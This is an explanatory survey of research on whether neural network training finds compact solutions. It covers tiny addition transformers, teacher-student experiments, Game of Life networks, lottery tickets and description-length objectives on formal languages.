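Zarechnev (2026) built the 57-parameter network, presented in *MicroAdder*, with help from the AI model Claude. The network learned all 57 parameters from a random start and solves all 10,010 test problems correctly. The project's code page, evindor's *MicroAdder*, describes the accompanying write-up as a weekend project and not a real scientific paper, but anyone can run the code and check the network.

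The network represents each token with five numbers, two for the digit and three for the position. The ten digits are equally spaced along an arc of a circle, so three parameters (the radius, the starting angle and the spacing) describe all of them. One attention head uses the positions to find the correct column.

*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows how the next step works in a slightly larger version. Attention splits about evenly between the column's two digits. Height on the arc rises with the digit, so the height of the average point indicates the sum. The feedforward network's two hidden units together detect whether the sum is at least 10.

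Zarechnev got from 67 parameters to 57 by using one block of ten weights to feed digits into attention, write out the feedforward network's result, and choose the answer digit. According to Zarechnev, this also changed how the network carries. Earlier versions predicted carries from the input digits, while the 57-parameter network passes them along through the answer digits it has already written. If so, training arrived at the same basic method that Ganesan's agent used. However, the introduction to the same write-up still describes prediction from the input digits, so this part of the mechanism is less certain than the rest.

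Gradient descent needed help to shrink the network to this size. Zarechnev started from another contestant's 242-parameter design and cut it down in twelve steps, usually by finding something redundant in the trained weights, building the simplification into the architecture and training again from scratch. For example, one version could place its digits on an ellipse, but the trained ellipse was within 0.5% of a circle, so the next version used a circle and saved a parameter. In another version, training had brought a row of attention weights close to zero but couldn't delete them, so Zarechnev removed the row, which saved three parameters.

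Two simplifications that failed in a 170-parameter network worked in a 74-parameter one. In the larger network, using a single set of normalisation weights (which rescale the numbers between steps) limited accuracy to 61.5%, and restricting the attention output to rank 1 cut it to 0.08%. Zarechnev had made other changes in between, including replacing two attention heads with one, so the smaller size may not be why the simplifications later worked. Either way, the earlier failures were poor evidence about whether training could reach a smaller solution.

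### Practice with carries

The training data mattered as much as the architecture. A carry can only pass through a column whose digits add up to exactly 9, and only 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs do, so each extra column makes a chain of carries ten times rarer. A carry that starts in the lowest column and runs through the other nine, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, turns up about once in two billion random problems, so a training set of random problems will almost never include one.

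Zarechnev therefore filled 80% of the early training data with problems that involve many carries, then lowered that share steadily to zero. A previous version of this curriculum used 30% and removed the extra carries once the network got more than 90% of digits right. The fixed schedule avoids the loop that this rule caused at a high share, in which accuracy rose, the extra carries disappeared, accuracy fell, and the carries came back.

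With the old curriculum, about 1 in 10 random seeds succeeded at 75 parameters. (A seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights.) With the new one, 3 out of 3 succeeded at 74. If the success rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would happen only one time in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. But three runs are too few to support Zarechnev's claim that the new curriculum works for 100% of seeds, since a method that works half the time would also succeed three times in a row one time in eight. Zarechnev also changed the share of carries and the schedule together, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

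The evidence is thinner for the smallest network, which has 57 parameters. The code page lists one working seed, which shows that training can find the solution but not how often it does. That run takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. The network gets almost no complete answers right at first, then switches to a general method at around step 44,000 of 60,000.

The 74-parameter architecture could represent addition whichever curriculum Zarechnev used. The choice of examples seems to have determined whether training usually found a compact solution or usually missed it.

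### How big is the gap?

Zarechnev calls the difference between the smallest hand-coded and trained networks the "discoverability gap" and measures it as a ratio of 1.43. This is the trained network's 57 parameters divided by 40, the upper end of the 36 to 40 range for three hand-coded networks. The ratio changes a lot depending on which hand-coded network is used and how parameters are counted.

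| Hand-coded network | Parameters | 57 divided by this number |
|---|---|---|
| alexlitz's design, counting every weight that isn't zero | 95 | 0.6 |
| Zarechnev's range | 36 to 40 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| AdderBoard's smallest in April 2026 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Ganesan's | 5 | 11.4 |

The 0.6 is unfair to the hand-coded network, because the trained network's figure would also rise if it were counted the same way. The gap was nearly 6 in April under the contest's rules. The last row is correct only if nobody had trained a network with fewer than 57 parameters by October.

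Contestants have also found many ways to lower the parameter count without making the network do less. alexlitz gives figures from 95 down to about 12 for the same basic design, depending on small changes and on whether parts such as identity matrices and embeddings count. *TinyAdder*, the code for that design, includes a nine-parameter version that, according to its notes, stretches the rules. Ganesan's agents got the count down to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the Python code, but a stricter counter put the total back to five.

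The rules also lower the trained network's parameter count. Zarechnev froze four numbers that describe the positions and set six others to zero, and none of the ten count. The investment firm Paradigm runs a separate contest on the same task. Its *About the Addition Competition* says that frozen parameters and most other stored numbers count there.

A bigger problem is that the ratio compares different architectures. A more informative test would be to train a hand-coded network's architecture from random weights and see whether it reaches the known solution. Someone in ks2048's discussion asked whether anyone had tried this with the 36-parameter design. The only answer was that the design needs 64-bit numbers, so gradient descent probably wouldn't find the solution. Part of the gap may exist because nobody has tried to train the right architecture.

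The trained entries also depend on more than gradient descent. People and AI assistants chose which weights to share or freeze and which examples to train on, often after many failed attempts. The rules also allow evolutionary search, and one 275-parameter entry is a compressed version of the trained 311-parameter network. An entry in the trained table therefore needn't be a solution that gradient descent reaches from an ordinary random start.

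A perfect score doesn't prove that a network can add any two 10-digit numbers. A set of 10,000 random problems has only about a one in five chance of containing even one carry that passes through five or more columns, so long chains are tested mostly by the ten edge cases. The 99% threshold is an even weaker test, since Liu calculates that a network that combines only three columns would score 99.5%. These networks also may not handle longer numbers. A commenter on Hacker News reported that the trained 311-parameter network answered 12,345,678,900 + 1 with 96,913,456,789.

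Nobody has proved a minimum parameter count for hand-coded or trained networks, so both records are only upper limits. The hand-coded record fell from 36 parameters to 5 in eight months, and nothing rules out 4. The trained record fell from 6,080 to 57 within a few weeks, mostly because people found architectures and training data that made small solutions easier for gradient descent to reach. Bits would be a better measure of the minimum than parameters, since a single parameter with enough digits can store a whole dataset, as Boué demonstrated.

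## Networks trained to copy a smaller network that is known in advance

The smallest hand-coded and trained adding networks have different architectures, so comparing their sizes doesn't show whether training could have found the hand-coded solution. Teacher-student experiments avoid this problem. A researcher fixes the weights of one network, the teacher, then trains a second network, the student, from random weights to match the teacher's outputs. If the student has the same architecture and at least as many neurons, a perfect solution exists, because the student could hold a copy of the teacher's weights. When such a student fails, the cause is training, not a lack of capacity. Researchers mostly measure compactness in these experiments by the number of neurons.

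### Students that get stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a very simple teacher, which adds up the outputs of $k$ ReLU neurons:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\ \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Each neuron's weights $\mathbf{v}_i$ define an arrow. The neuron outputs zero for inputs that point away from the arrow, and its output grows as the input moves in the arrow's direction. The teacher's arrows all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The student is the same kind of network, with $n$ neurons. The loss is the exact average error over all inputs from a bell-curve distribution, so a shortage of data can't explain any failures.

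Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20 neurons. This is how often the student got stuck:

| Neurons in the teacher | Student of the same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | never | never |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | never |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | never |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | never |

The student always succeeded when the teacher had fewer than six neurons. The stuck students were at spurious local minima, weight settings where any small change raises the loss even though a better setting exists elsewhere. Very slow progress can look the same as being stuck, so Safran and Shamir proved that these minima are real. They used exact arithmetic to check that, at each stopping point, the slope was almost zero, the loss curved upwards in every direction, and the loss was well above zero. Together,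 these facts guarantee a true local minimum within about two millionths of the stopping point. The result also covers nearly all teachers with random weights if the inputs have enough dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other.

The three students that failed to copy the six-neuron teacher all ended up in the same arrangement. In each student, five neurons are each about 0.99 times a different teacher neuron plus 0.31 times the sixth teacher neuron. The student's remaining neuron points about 140 degrees away from the sixth teacher neuron. To reach the perfect solution, it would have to turn to match that neuron while the other five lost their 0.31 components. But the first small step towards this solution raises the loss, so gradient descent doesn't take it.

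The loss at this point is about 0.025, less than 1% of the loss of a network that always outputs zero, so the student approximates the teacher well without finding its exact solution.

Two extra neurons were enough to prevent every failure in these experiments. Safran and Shamir conjecture that a sufficiently wide student has no bad local minima, but they warn that such minima might reappear at larger sizes.

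### Some teachers are harder to copy

Teachers with neurons at right angles are convenient to analyse, but they may be unusually easy or hard to copy. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared several kinds of teacher. They define a teacher's learnability as the probability that a student reaches zero loss, averaged over random starting weights and training data. They counted a run as reaching zero loss if its loss fell below $10^{-18}$. Learnability depends on the optimiser and on how many neurons the student has for each neuron in the teacher.

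Each neuron in these networks also has a bias, which shifts the point where it switches on, and an output weight, which can be positive or negative. In one kind of teacher, the neurons point in directions that are as different as possible, and half of the output weights are negative. In another, the directions are random. In the third, all the neurons point within 22.5 degrees of a common direction and have the same output weight. With two inputs and a student of the same size as the teacher, these were the success rates:

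| Neurons in the teacher | Very different neurons | Random neurons | Similar neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

With 16 neurons, about a fifth of the runs finished, and at most about 10% of those succeeded. More inputs generally made copying easier. With four neurons and eight inputs, for example, the success rates were 82%, 79% and 63%.

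Many of the failures happened because training pushed a ReLU neuron's kink, the point where the neuron switches on, past all the data. The neuron then either output zero for every example, like the dead neurons in Liu's adding networks, or acted as a linear function on all of them. This happened more often when the teacher's neurons were similar to each other.

When the teacher's neurons were very different from one another, students that failed to copy the teacher more often had all their neurons in bounds. In a simplified version with two neurons, both student neurons settled on the same teacher neuron, leaving the other teacher neuron unmatched.

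Adam, a popular form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, succeeded no more often than the basic method. Making the output weights learn faster and the biases learn more slowly did help. In experiments with a single neuron, students that started with the wrong sign on the output weight never succeeded. Sandbrink and colleagues reasoned that the sign needs time to change before the neuron drifts out of bounds.

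These success rates are all for students the same size as the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which students rarely matched hard teachers, even with twice as many neurons. So two spare neurons are not enough in general, and for some targets, such as certain versions of parity, gradient methods provably fail at any practical size.

### The Game of Life in 25 weights

A known compact solution can also come from a rule invented for another purpose, such as Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

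Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, built a network by hand that predicts the next step with 25 weights. It is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights at every position on the grid. Let $N$ be the number of live neighbours, and let $c$ be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. The network computes

$$a = \max(0,\ N + 0.1c - 3)$$
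$$b = \max(0,\ N + c - 2)$$
$$y = \max(0,\ b - 10a)$$

The result $y$ is 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 if it won't. With two live neighbours, a live cell has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so it survives, while a dead cell has $b = 0$ and stays dead. With four or more live neighbours, $a$ is at least 1 and $-10a$ outweighs $b$, so the cell will be dead. Two more weights turn $y$ into a prediction close to 0 or 1.

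Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of exactly this shape from random weights, on a million boards each. Only three (4.7%) learned the rule. Most networks succeeded only at sizes with at least three times as many filters, which are the small blocks of weights that the network slides across the grid. Each filter has weights for the output of every filter in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows faster than the number of filters. The table gives their results in numbers of weights.

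| Steps to predict | Weights in the smallest network | Filters needed for a success rate above 50% | Weights in that larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 times as many | 85 |
| 2 | 48 | 4 times as many | 453 |
| 3 | 71 | more than 24 times as many | more than 24,000 |

No network of the smallest size learned to predict two or more steps. For three steps, even a network with about 350 times the necessary number of weights was not reliable.

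The choice of training examples mattered, as it did with carries in addition. When 35% of the cells on the training boards were alive, the success rate of the smallest one-step network rose to 14%. But in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), which also used specially chosen boards, no network of the smallest size learned three or more steps. Without giving figures, the paper also mentions similar behaviour with genetic algorithms and other methods that don't use gradients, so the difficulty may not be specific to gradient descent.

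The choice of activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies) mattered even more. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, trained the same 25-weight network with different functions in place of ReLU, with 16 runs for each. ReLU failed in all 16 runs, which would happen nearly half the time if its true success rate were 4.7%. Squaring the input worked in 15 of the 16 runs, and so did SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero before it rises.

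In another version, the network could also learn the slope of its activation function for negative inputs. It succeeded in 124 of 128 runs when all its weights could change too. It succeeded in all 128 when the weights outside the first layer stayed at their random starting values, which left only 23 numbers to learn.

Ahmed and Davis suggest that ReLU suits this task badly. A cell lives only if it has neither too few nor too many live neighbours, but a ReLU neuron's output never falls as its input rises. Networks using any of the three fixed activation functions they tested that both rise and fall succeeded in at least half of runs, while networks using those that only rise succeeded in at most a quarter. This explanation fits the results, but the functions also differ in other ways, such as smoothness. Either way, the large gap that Springer and Kenyon measured for one step applies mostly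 to ReLU networks, and it nearly disappears with a different activation function and no extra weights.

### Lucky starting weights

Springer and Kenyon explain their results with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. Under this hypothesis, a large network with random weights contains a few small subnetworks, called winning tickets, whose starting weights happen to let them learn the task on their own. Large networks succeed because they have more subnetworks and so are more likely to contain a winning ticket, while most of their other weights contribute little. This would explain why people can often remove 90% or more of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance.

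A rough count for the Game of Life shows how a modest increase in size could turn a rare success into a common one. The smallest network has two filters in its first layer and one in its second. A network with three times as many filters has six and three, so it contains 45 different subnetworks of the smallest size. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 89%. The true chance should be lower because the subnetworks share filters, and because they train together and can interfere with each other.

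Starting weights matter in small networks. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a network that had learned the rule, flipped the sign of one weight at random, and trained it again. It failed about 20% of the time, and with four to six flips it failed more than half the time. In the teacher-student experiments, Sandbrink and colleagues found that students succeeded more often when their neurons started out similar to the teacher's. They compare a teacher whose neurons are very different from one another to a lottery with more winning tickets. But starting similarity was no better than chance at predicting which students would get stuck with all their neurons in bounds, so luck at the start is only part of the explanation.

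Ahmed and Davis object to treating learning as a lucky search that needs scale. Their results don't refute the lottery ticket hypothesis, since a better activation function could turn nearly every ticket into a winner. But they do show that the hypothesis can't be used to predict how large a network must be for a given task, because the size depends heavily on other design choices. A more direct test, which Springer and Kenyon didn't run, would be to find a working 25-weight subnetwork inside a larger trained one, reset it to its starting weights and train it alone. For the Game of Life, the hypothesis is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of why small ReLU networks are unreliable.

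### Fractured and factored networks

The skull experiment by Kumar and colleagues is also a kind of teacher-student experiment, with the evolved network as the teacher. The student reproduces the teacher's picture almost perfectly but produces it by a much messier mechanism.

Kumar and colleagues call the student's internal representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing the left and right halves of a symmetrical skull. It is entangled because jobs that should be separate use the same parts, so a change to one feature disturbs others. The evolved network is closer to what they call a unified factored representation, in which each job has a single mechanism, separate from the others.

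Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, perhaps even in large language models. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This suggests that it had no single mechanism for addition, though wrong answers are only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but they point out that it may have either a unified mechanism or fractured ones that cover more cases.

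The evolved network in the skull experiment is small and has irregular connections. When Kumar and colleagues tried to train that architecture from random weights, gradient descent couldn't reproduce the picture at all. It succeeded only after they had converted the network into a larger, standard one with many more possible connections between layers, and even then it didn't find the evolved network's mechanism.

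Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's pattern of connections and trained the remaining weights from random values to try to get closer to the evolved solution. Some internal patterns became symmetrical, but training never reached that solution.

They also tried pruning the trained network by removing neurons whose activity nearly duplicates that of another neuron in the same layer, retraining, and repeating. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns tidier. Three standard pruning methods, including the one used to find lottery tickets, left the same number of weights, but the resulting networks scored zero for tidiness. Networks that are equally compact by parameter count can therefore have very different mechanisms. They measured tidiness only roughly, as the share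 of weights that one can change slightly while an AI model still recognises the object in the picture.

Do and colleagues also argue that extra width makes tidy solutions rarer, because they fill a shrinking share of the weight settings that fit the picture. But their proof counts a network as tidy only if each neuron has just a few nonzero incoming weights, so most of the weights in a wide network would have to be exactly zero. Such settings have zero volume, so their share is zero at every width above that small number and can't explain why some widths work better than others.

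### Is one picture a fair test?

A network that draws only one skull gains little from using the same mechanism for both halves. If it had to draw thousands of different skulls, a single mechanism for symmetry might be much easier to learn than thousands of separate corrections. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave the experiment to future work. They add that more data wouldn't settle the matter for subjects with few examples.

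The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Picbreeder's users picked out interesting images from a vast number of shapeless ones, and each image came from a network that could already draw it. That gradient descent found less elegant ways to draw them is to be expected. Human taste may have shaped the mechanisms too, since people tend to like symmetry and could build on it once it appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry emerged long before anything that looked like a skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the process with AI models in place of human users. It produced a skull network that was less fractured than the ones trained by gradient descent but had no separate controls for features such as the mouth and eyes.

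Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier work that used the same evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks directly toward finished Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that part of the problem is aiming directly at a fixed target, whatever the search method. The effect of the compression penalty that Sheppard and colleagues used on the butterfly is consistent with this, because gradient descent found more regular patterns once the objective rewarded them.

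A factored network isn't necessarily the most compact one. Kumar and colleagues note that the shortest description of a skull might leave out a separate control for the jaw, since drawing a single still picture doesn't require one. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that training fails to find a well-organised mechanism than that it fails to find the smallest one.

### When a larger network still contains the small one

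Extra size helped training reach the right function in all of these experiments, but whether it also led to a compact mechanism depends on how tightly the function constrains the weights. In the one-layer networks that Sandbrink and colleagues studied, a student can reach zero loss only if every teacher neuron has at least one matching student neuron, apart from some special symmetrical cases. A wider student that succeeds therefore contains the teacher's mechanism, plus spare neurons that share its computation or cancel out. The skull network has 12 layers between its input and output, and many different mechanisms can produce the same picture, so a network could copy the picture perfectly without containing a compact mechanism. Large language models are also deep, so good performance alone can't show that they contain one, although their far more varied training data may push them more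 strongly to reuse what they learn.

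## Formal languages: does rewarding short descriptions help?

An ordinary loss doesn't favor compact solutions. One possible remedy is to add a penalty for every bit needed to describe the network. Researchers have tried this mostly on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. For a small formal language, a person can build a perfect network and count its bits.

### Bits for the model and bits for the data

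Two-part description length treats learning as sending a message. The sender first describes a model $H$, then uses it to describe the data $D$, and the total length is

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

The second part measures surprise. If the model gave a symbol the probability $q$, that symbol adds $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is the ordinary loss for predicting the next symbol, so the only new part is the number of bits needed to describe the model.

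Strings in the language $a^nb^n$ have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose that after each a, the b's begin with probability 0.3. A model with these probabilities needs 0.51 bits to encode each a after the first, 1.74 bits for the first b, and none for the rest, because the number of a's determines it. The string aaabbb takes about 2.8 bits, and the average string takes 2.94. No model can average fewer bits in the long run, but one can on a finite sample by memorising which strings came up. Because the bits needed to describe the model also count, memorising helps only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model's description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also points out that at most $2^k$ models can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit by luck.

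The usual penalties measure the size of the weights, not the number of bits needed to describe them. An L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty, which is closely related to weight decay, adds up their squares. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, instead write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in the fraction. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but it takes more bits because it is 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10. A small weight with many digits can therefore hold a lot of memorised data, like Boué's single parameter. In one of their searches on $a^nb^n$, an L2 penalty cut the sum of squared weights from 15 to 2.9, while the network's description grew from 139 to 600 bits.

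Weight size can track description length if the weights can take only a few values. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved this for transformers that apply the same block in a loop and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the smallest possible weight norm, in suitable units, approaches $K/\log_2 K$ as $K$ grows. Most of the information in such a network is in the positions of its nonzero weights, and specifying each position takes roughly $\log_2 K$ bits. A program of a million bits would need about 50,000 nonzero weights. This might help explain why weight decay often works well, but the theorem covers only the best possible weights, not how training behaves.

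### Gradient descent from a perfect start

Abudy and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry information from one step to the next. For each of six languages, they had a perfect network, meaning one whose probabilities match the true ones, not just one whose best guess is right. Some of these networks were built by hand, and others were found by earlier searches.

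For three of the languages, they had perfect networks that gradient descent can train. Starting from the perfect weights, they trained these networks for 1,000 passes through the data with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. They couldn't use description length as the objective because the number of bits needed to encode a fraction jumps erratically as the weight changes, so it has no useful slope. The table gives the approximate number of bits needed to encode the weights.

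| Language | Perfect weights | Trained with no penalty | Trained with L1 | Trained with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 274 | 5,524 | 5,854 | 5,610 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 599 | 20,043 | 20,541 | 19,909 |
| Matched brackets | 148 | 4,876 | 5,138 | 4,874 |

Predictions also got worse. On matched brackets, the perfect network's test score was 0.8% above the theoretical optimum. After training, it was 1.0% above with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2.

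Training moves the network away from the perfect weights because a finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly. If the b's begin after 31% of the a's in the sample instead of 30%, the gradient pushes the network's prediction towards 31%. On matched brackets, training without a penalty improved the fit by about a quarter of a bit out of 1,544 but lengthened the description of the weights by more than 4,700 bits. A penalty also moves the network away from the perfect weights, because it pulls every nonzero weight towards zero, whether or not the network needs it.

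The growth in bits makes the damage look worse than it is. Moving a weight from 1 to 1.0003 changes its fraction from 1/1 to 10,003/10,000, which takes more bits to write even if the network still counts brackets in the same way. Rounding the weights might undo much of the growth. Abudy and colleagues also used only one random seed and tried only one strength for each penalty, so a weaker penalty might do less harm. Still, none of the three objectives would keep training at one of these perfect solutions if it arrived there.

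A different code can give a very different description length for the same network. In prequential coding, the sender transmits the answers one at a time, and a network trained on the earlier answers predicts the next one. The receiver can train an identical network as the answers arrive, so the sender doesn't have to transmit any weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits sent while the network is still learning put an upper limit on the description length of its final weights. However, the code behind this result gives short descriptions to whatever weights the training procedure tends to produce. A short description therefore means that the weights are unsurprising given the procedure, but they could still implement a complicated algorithm.

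### Genetic search on description length

A genetic algorithm doesn't need slopes, so Abudy and colleagues could use one to minimise description length. It repeatedly picks two networks from a population and replaces the worse-scoring one with a randomly changed copy of the other. A change can alter a weight, or add or remove neurons and connections. The starting population contained one perfect network among random ones.

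The next table gives the size of the network each search selected, with the gap between its test score and the optimum in brackets. The perfect networks differ from those in the gradient experiment, and size now includes structure as well as weights.

| Language | Perfect network | Description length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 139 bits | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
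| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 241 bits | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) |
| Brackets of one kind | 113 bits | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| Brackets of two kinds | 579 bits | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) |
| A fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

Description length did best on every language. The search kept the three smallest perfect networks at their original size and cut the other three roughly in half. (A gap can fall slightly below zero because the test set is finite.)

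But the search didn't always keep a perfect solution. For brackets of two kinds, it replaced the perfect network with a 327-bit approximation, which has a lower total because it is 252 bits shorter and needs only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. When Abudy and colleagues let only the weights change, the search found an exact solution of 490 bits. The number of bits lost to errors grows with the amount of data, while the size of the network stays the same, so rewarding short descriptions favours the true rule only when there is enough data. The 490-bit solution would need nearly 20 times as much data to overtake the approximation.

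Since every search had a perfect network in its starting population, the results show which solutions the objective favors, not whether a search would find them from scratch. Abudy and colleagues mention that earlier work with the same objective learned several formal languages perfectly but failed on a language with two kinds of brackets because of the limits of its search. Each genetic search also used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer.

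### A description length with slopes

Shaw and colleagues designed a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimise, and proved that it is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that as the transformer gets more layers and more room for input, the objective's minimum comes within a fixed number of bits of the shortest two-part description that any computable model could provide. That number doesn't depend on the data.

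The proof uses a transformer that imitates a general-purpose computer and stores the computer's program in extra tokens placed before the input. Each bit of the program adds one bit to the transformer's description length, and the machinery for running the program adds a constant. Any pattern that a short program can capture therefore has a short transformer description too, apart from that constant. However, the constant can exceed the rest of the description length on a small task, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training will get near the minimum of the objective.

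To create slopes, Shaw and colleagues give each weight a bell curve of possible values, $\beta$, instead of one exact value. All the weights in a group share a prior, $\alpha$, which is a mixture of several bell curves that training can also adjust. The cost of a weight in bits is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{\beta(w)}{\alpha(w)}\right]$$

A weight whose curve equals the prior takes no bits to describe, which suits weights that the network doesn't use. If the prior consists of two narrow, equally common clusters, identifying a weight's cluster takes one bit. If the prior is a single curve a thousand times wider than the precision the weight needs, describing the weight takes about 10 bits. So the objective rewards networks that reuse a few values.

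In Shaw and colleagues' parity test, the training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings had 21 to 40. The hand-built transformer reads one position per layer and flips a running bit if that position holds a 1. Its weights take about 870 bits to encode, compared with about 2.8 million for the network trained from random weights on the same objective.

The 2.8 million bits are about 28 times the total for a network that has learned nothing. The training set has 100,000 yes-or-no answers, so listing them without a model takes about 100,000 bits, and a network with every weight at zero would add almost nothing to that. Parity is hard for transformers to learn, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even a useless network scores much better. The choice of optimiser wasn't the only problem either. Shaw and colleagues used Adam for these runs, and when they tried plain SGD, the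 weights still took 2.4 million bits and accuracy on the longer strings fell from 60.4% to 49.6%.

Their smaller copying network has 148 weights and copies four bits. In the hand-built solution, every weight is 0, 20 or −10, so a prior with three narrow clusters describes them all, and the total description length is about 99 bits. In the best run from random weights, the prior collapsed into one broad curve, and the total was 337 bits.

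The collapse could happen because random starting weights are spread out smoothly. A single broad curve describes a smooth spread well, so adjusting the prior to fit the weights merges its clusters. After that, no particular value is much shorter to encode than the values near it, so little pushes the weights back into clusters. The compact solution needs the weights and the prior to form clusters together, and clustering either one alone brings little benefit. Shaw and colleagues haven't tested a remedy, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

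The size of the penalty per bit also matters. In the copying task, training with the full penalty on the model's description length produced weights that took almost no bits to describe, but the network got only 54% of answers right. Training reached the 337-bit solution when the penalty was a hundredth as large.

### Searching for programs that write the weights

Another approach is to search through programs that print a network's weights, instead of searching through the weights directly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) does this with a search that favours short, fast programs.

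Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, rebuilt two of the experiments using Levin search, which runs programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $l$ runs for a time proportional to $2^{i-l}$, so each new phase admits longer programs and gives the shorter ones more time. The time limit keeps the search from getting stuck on a program that never stops.

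In one task, a single-layer network with 100 inputs has to count how many of them are 1. It can always count correctly only if all 100 weights are 1. It gets three training examples, which aren't enough to determine 100 weights, and gradient descent doesn't change a weight if its input is 0 in all three. Levin search found a program that solves the task and fits in four memory cells: 1, 0, 2, 0. The first two cells mean "output the contents of cell 0" and the last two mean "jump back to cell 0". Cell 0 contains a 1, so the program outputs 1 until it has filled in every weight. The search took 74 program runs.

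The second task needs the weights 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. A separate version by cybertronai used a different small programming language. Its search found a three-instruction program after 58 attempts, and the resulting network was right on all 200 unseen inputs.

These searches do reach compact solutions from scratch, but only where the right weights follow a pattern that a few instructions can express. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so Piepenbrock and Brugman limited programs to 10 memory cells, compared with 1,000 in the original, to keep the search from becoming too large. Schmidhuber's abstract restricts the success to "certain toy problems", and the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls the method "very general but not always practical". A follow-up by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*,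 instead describes the weights by a set of frequencies, much as audio compression describes a sound, which gives smooth patterns of weights short descriptions.

### Searching for small circuits

*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) describes a newer method for finding networks that work like logic circuits. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 if it is negative. The sum must also stay at least a certain margin away from zero, which limits how many inputs a neuron can use. For a neuron with $m$ inputs whose squared weights add up to $m$, the margin can be at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs that affect its output. A required margin of $\sqrt{m/3}$ therefore allows at most three relevant inputs, as long as the training data contain every combination of them. Such a neuron can only copy an input, compute AND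 or OR, or take a majority vote of three, with negative weights providing NOT.

The output of such a neuron jumps between two values, so gradient descent doesn't work on it directly. Elser and Lal instead give each training example its own copy of the network and impose two sets of conditions. Every neuron in every copy must follow its own rule, and all the copies must have the same weights and pass values correctly from one neuron to the next. Either set is easy to satisfy alone. The algorithm repeatedly finds a nearby point that satisfies each set and moves according to the difference between the two points. That difference can grow, which lets the search escape places where the points that satisfy each set are close but don't coincide.

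On the multiplication table for two-bit numbers, the method found a circuit with nine gates. An exhaustive search showed that the minimum is eight if the circuit can have any number of layers. However, Elser and Lal had already narrowed the network by trial and error.

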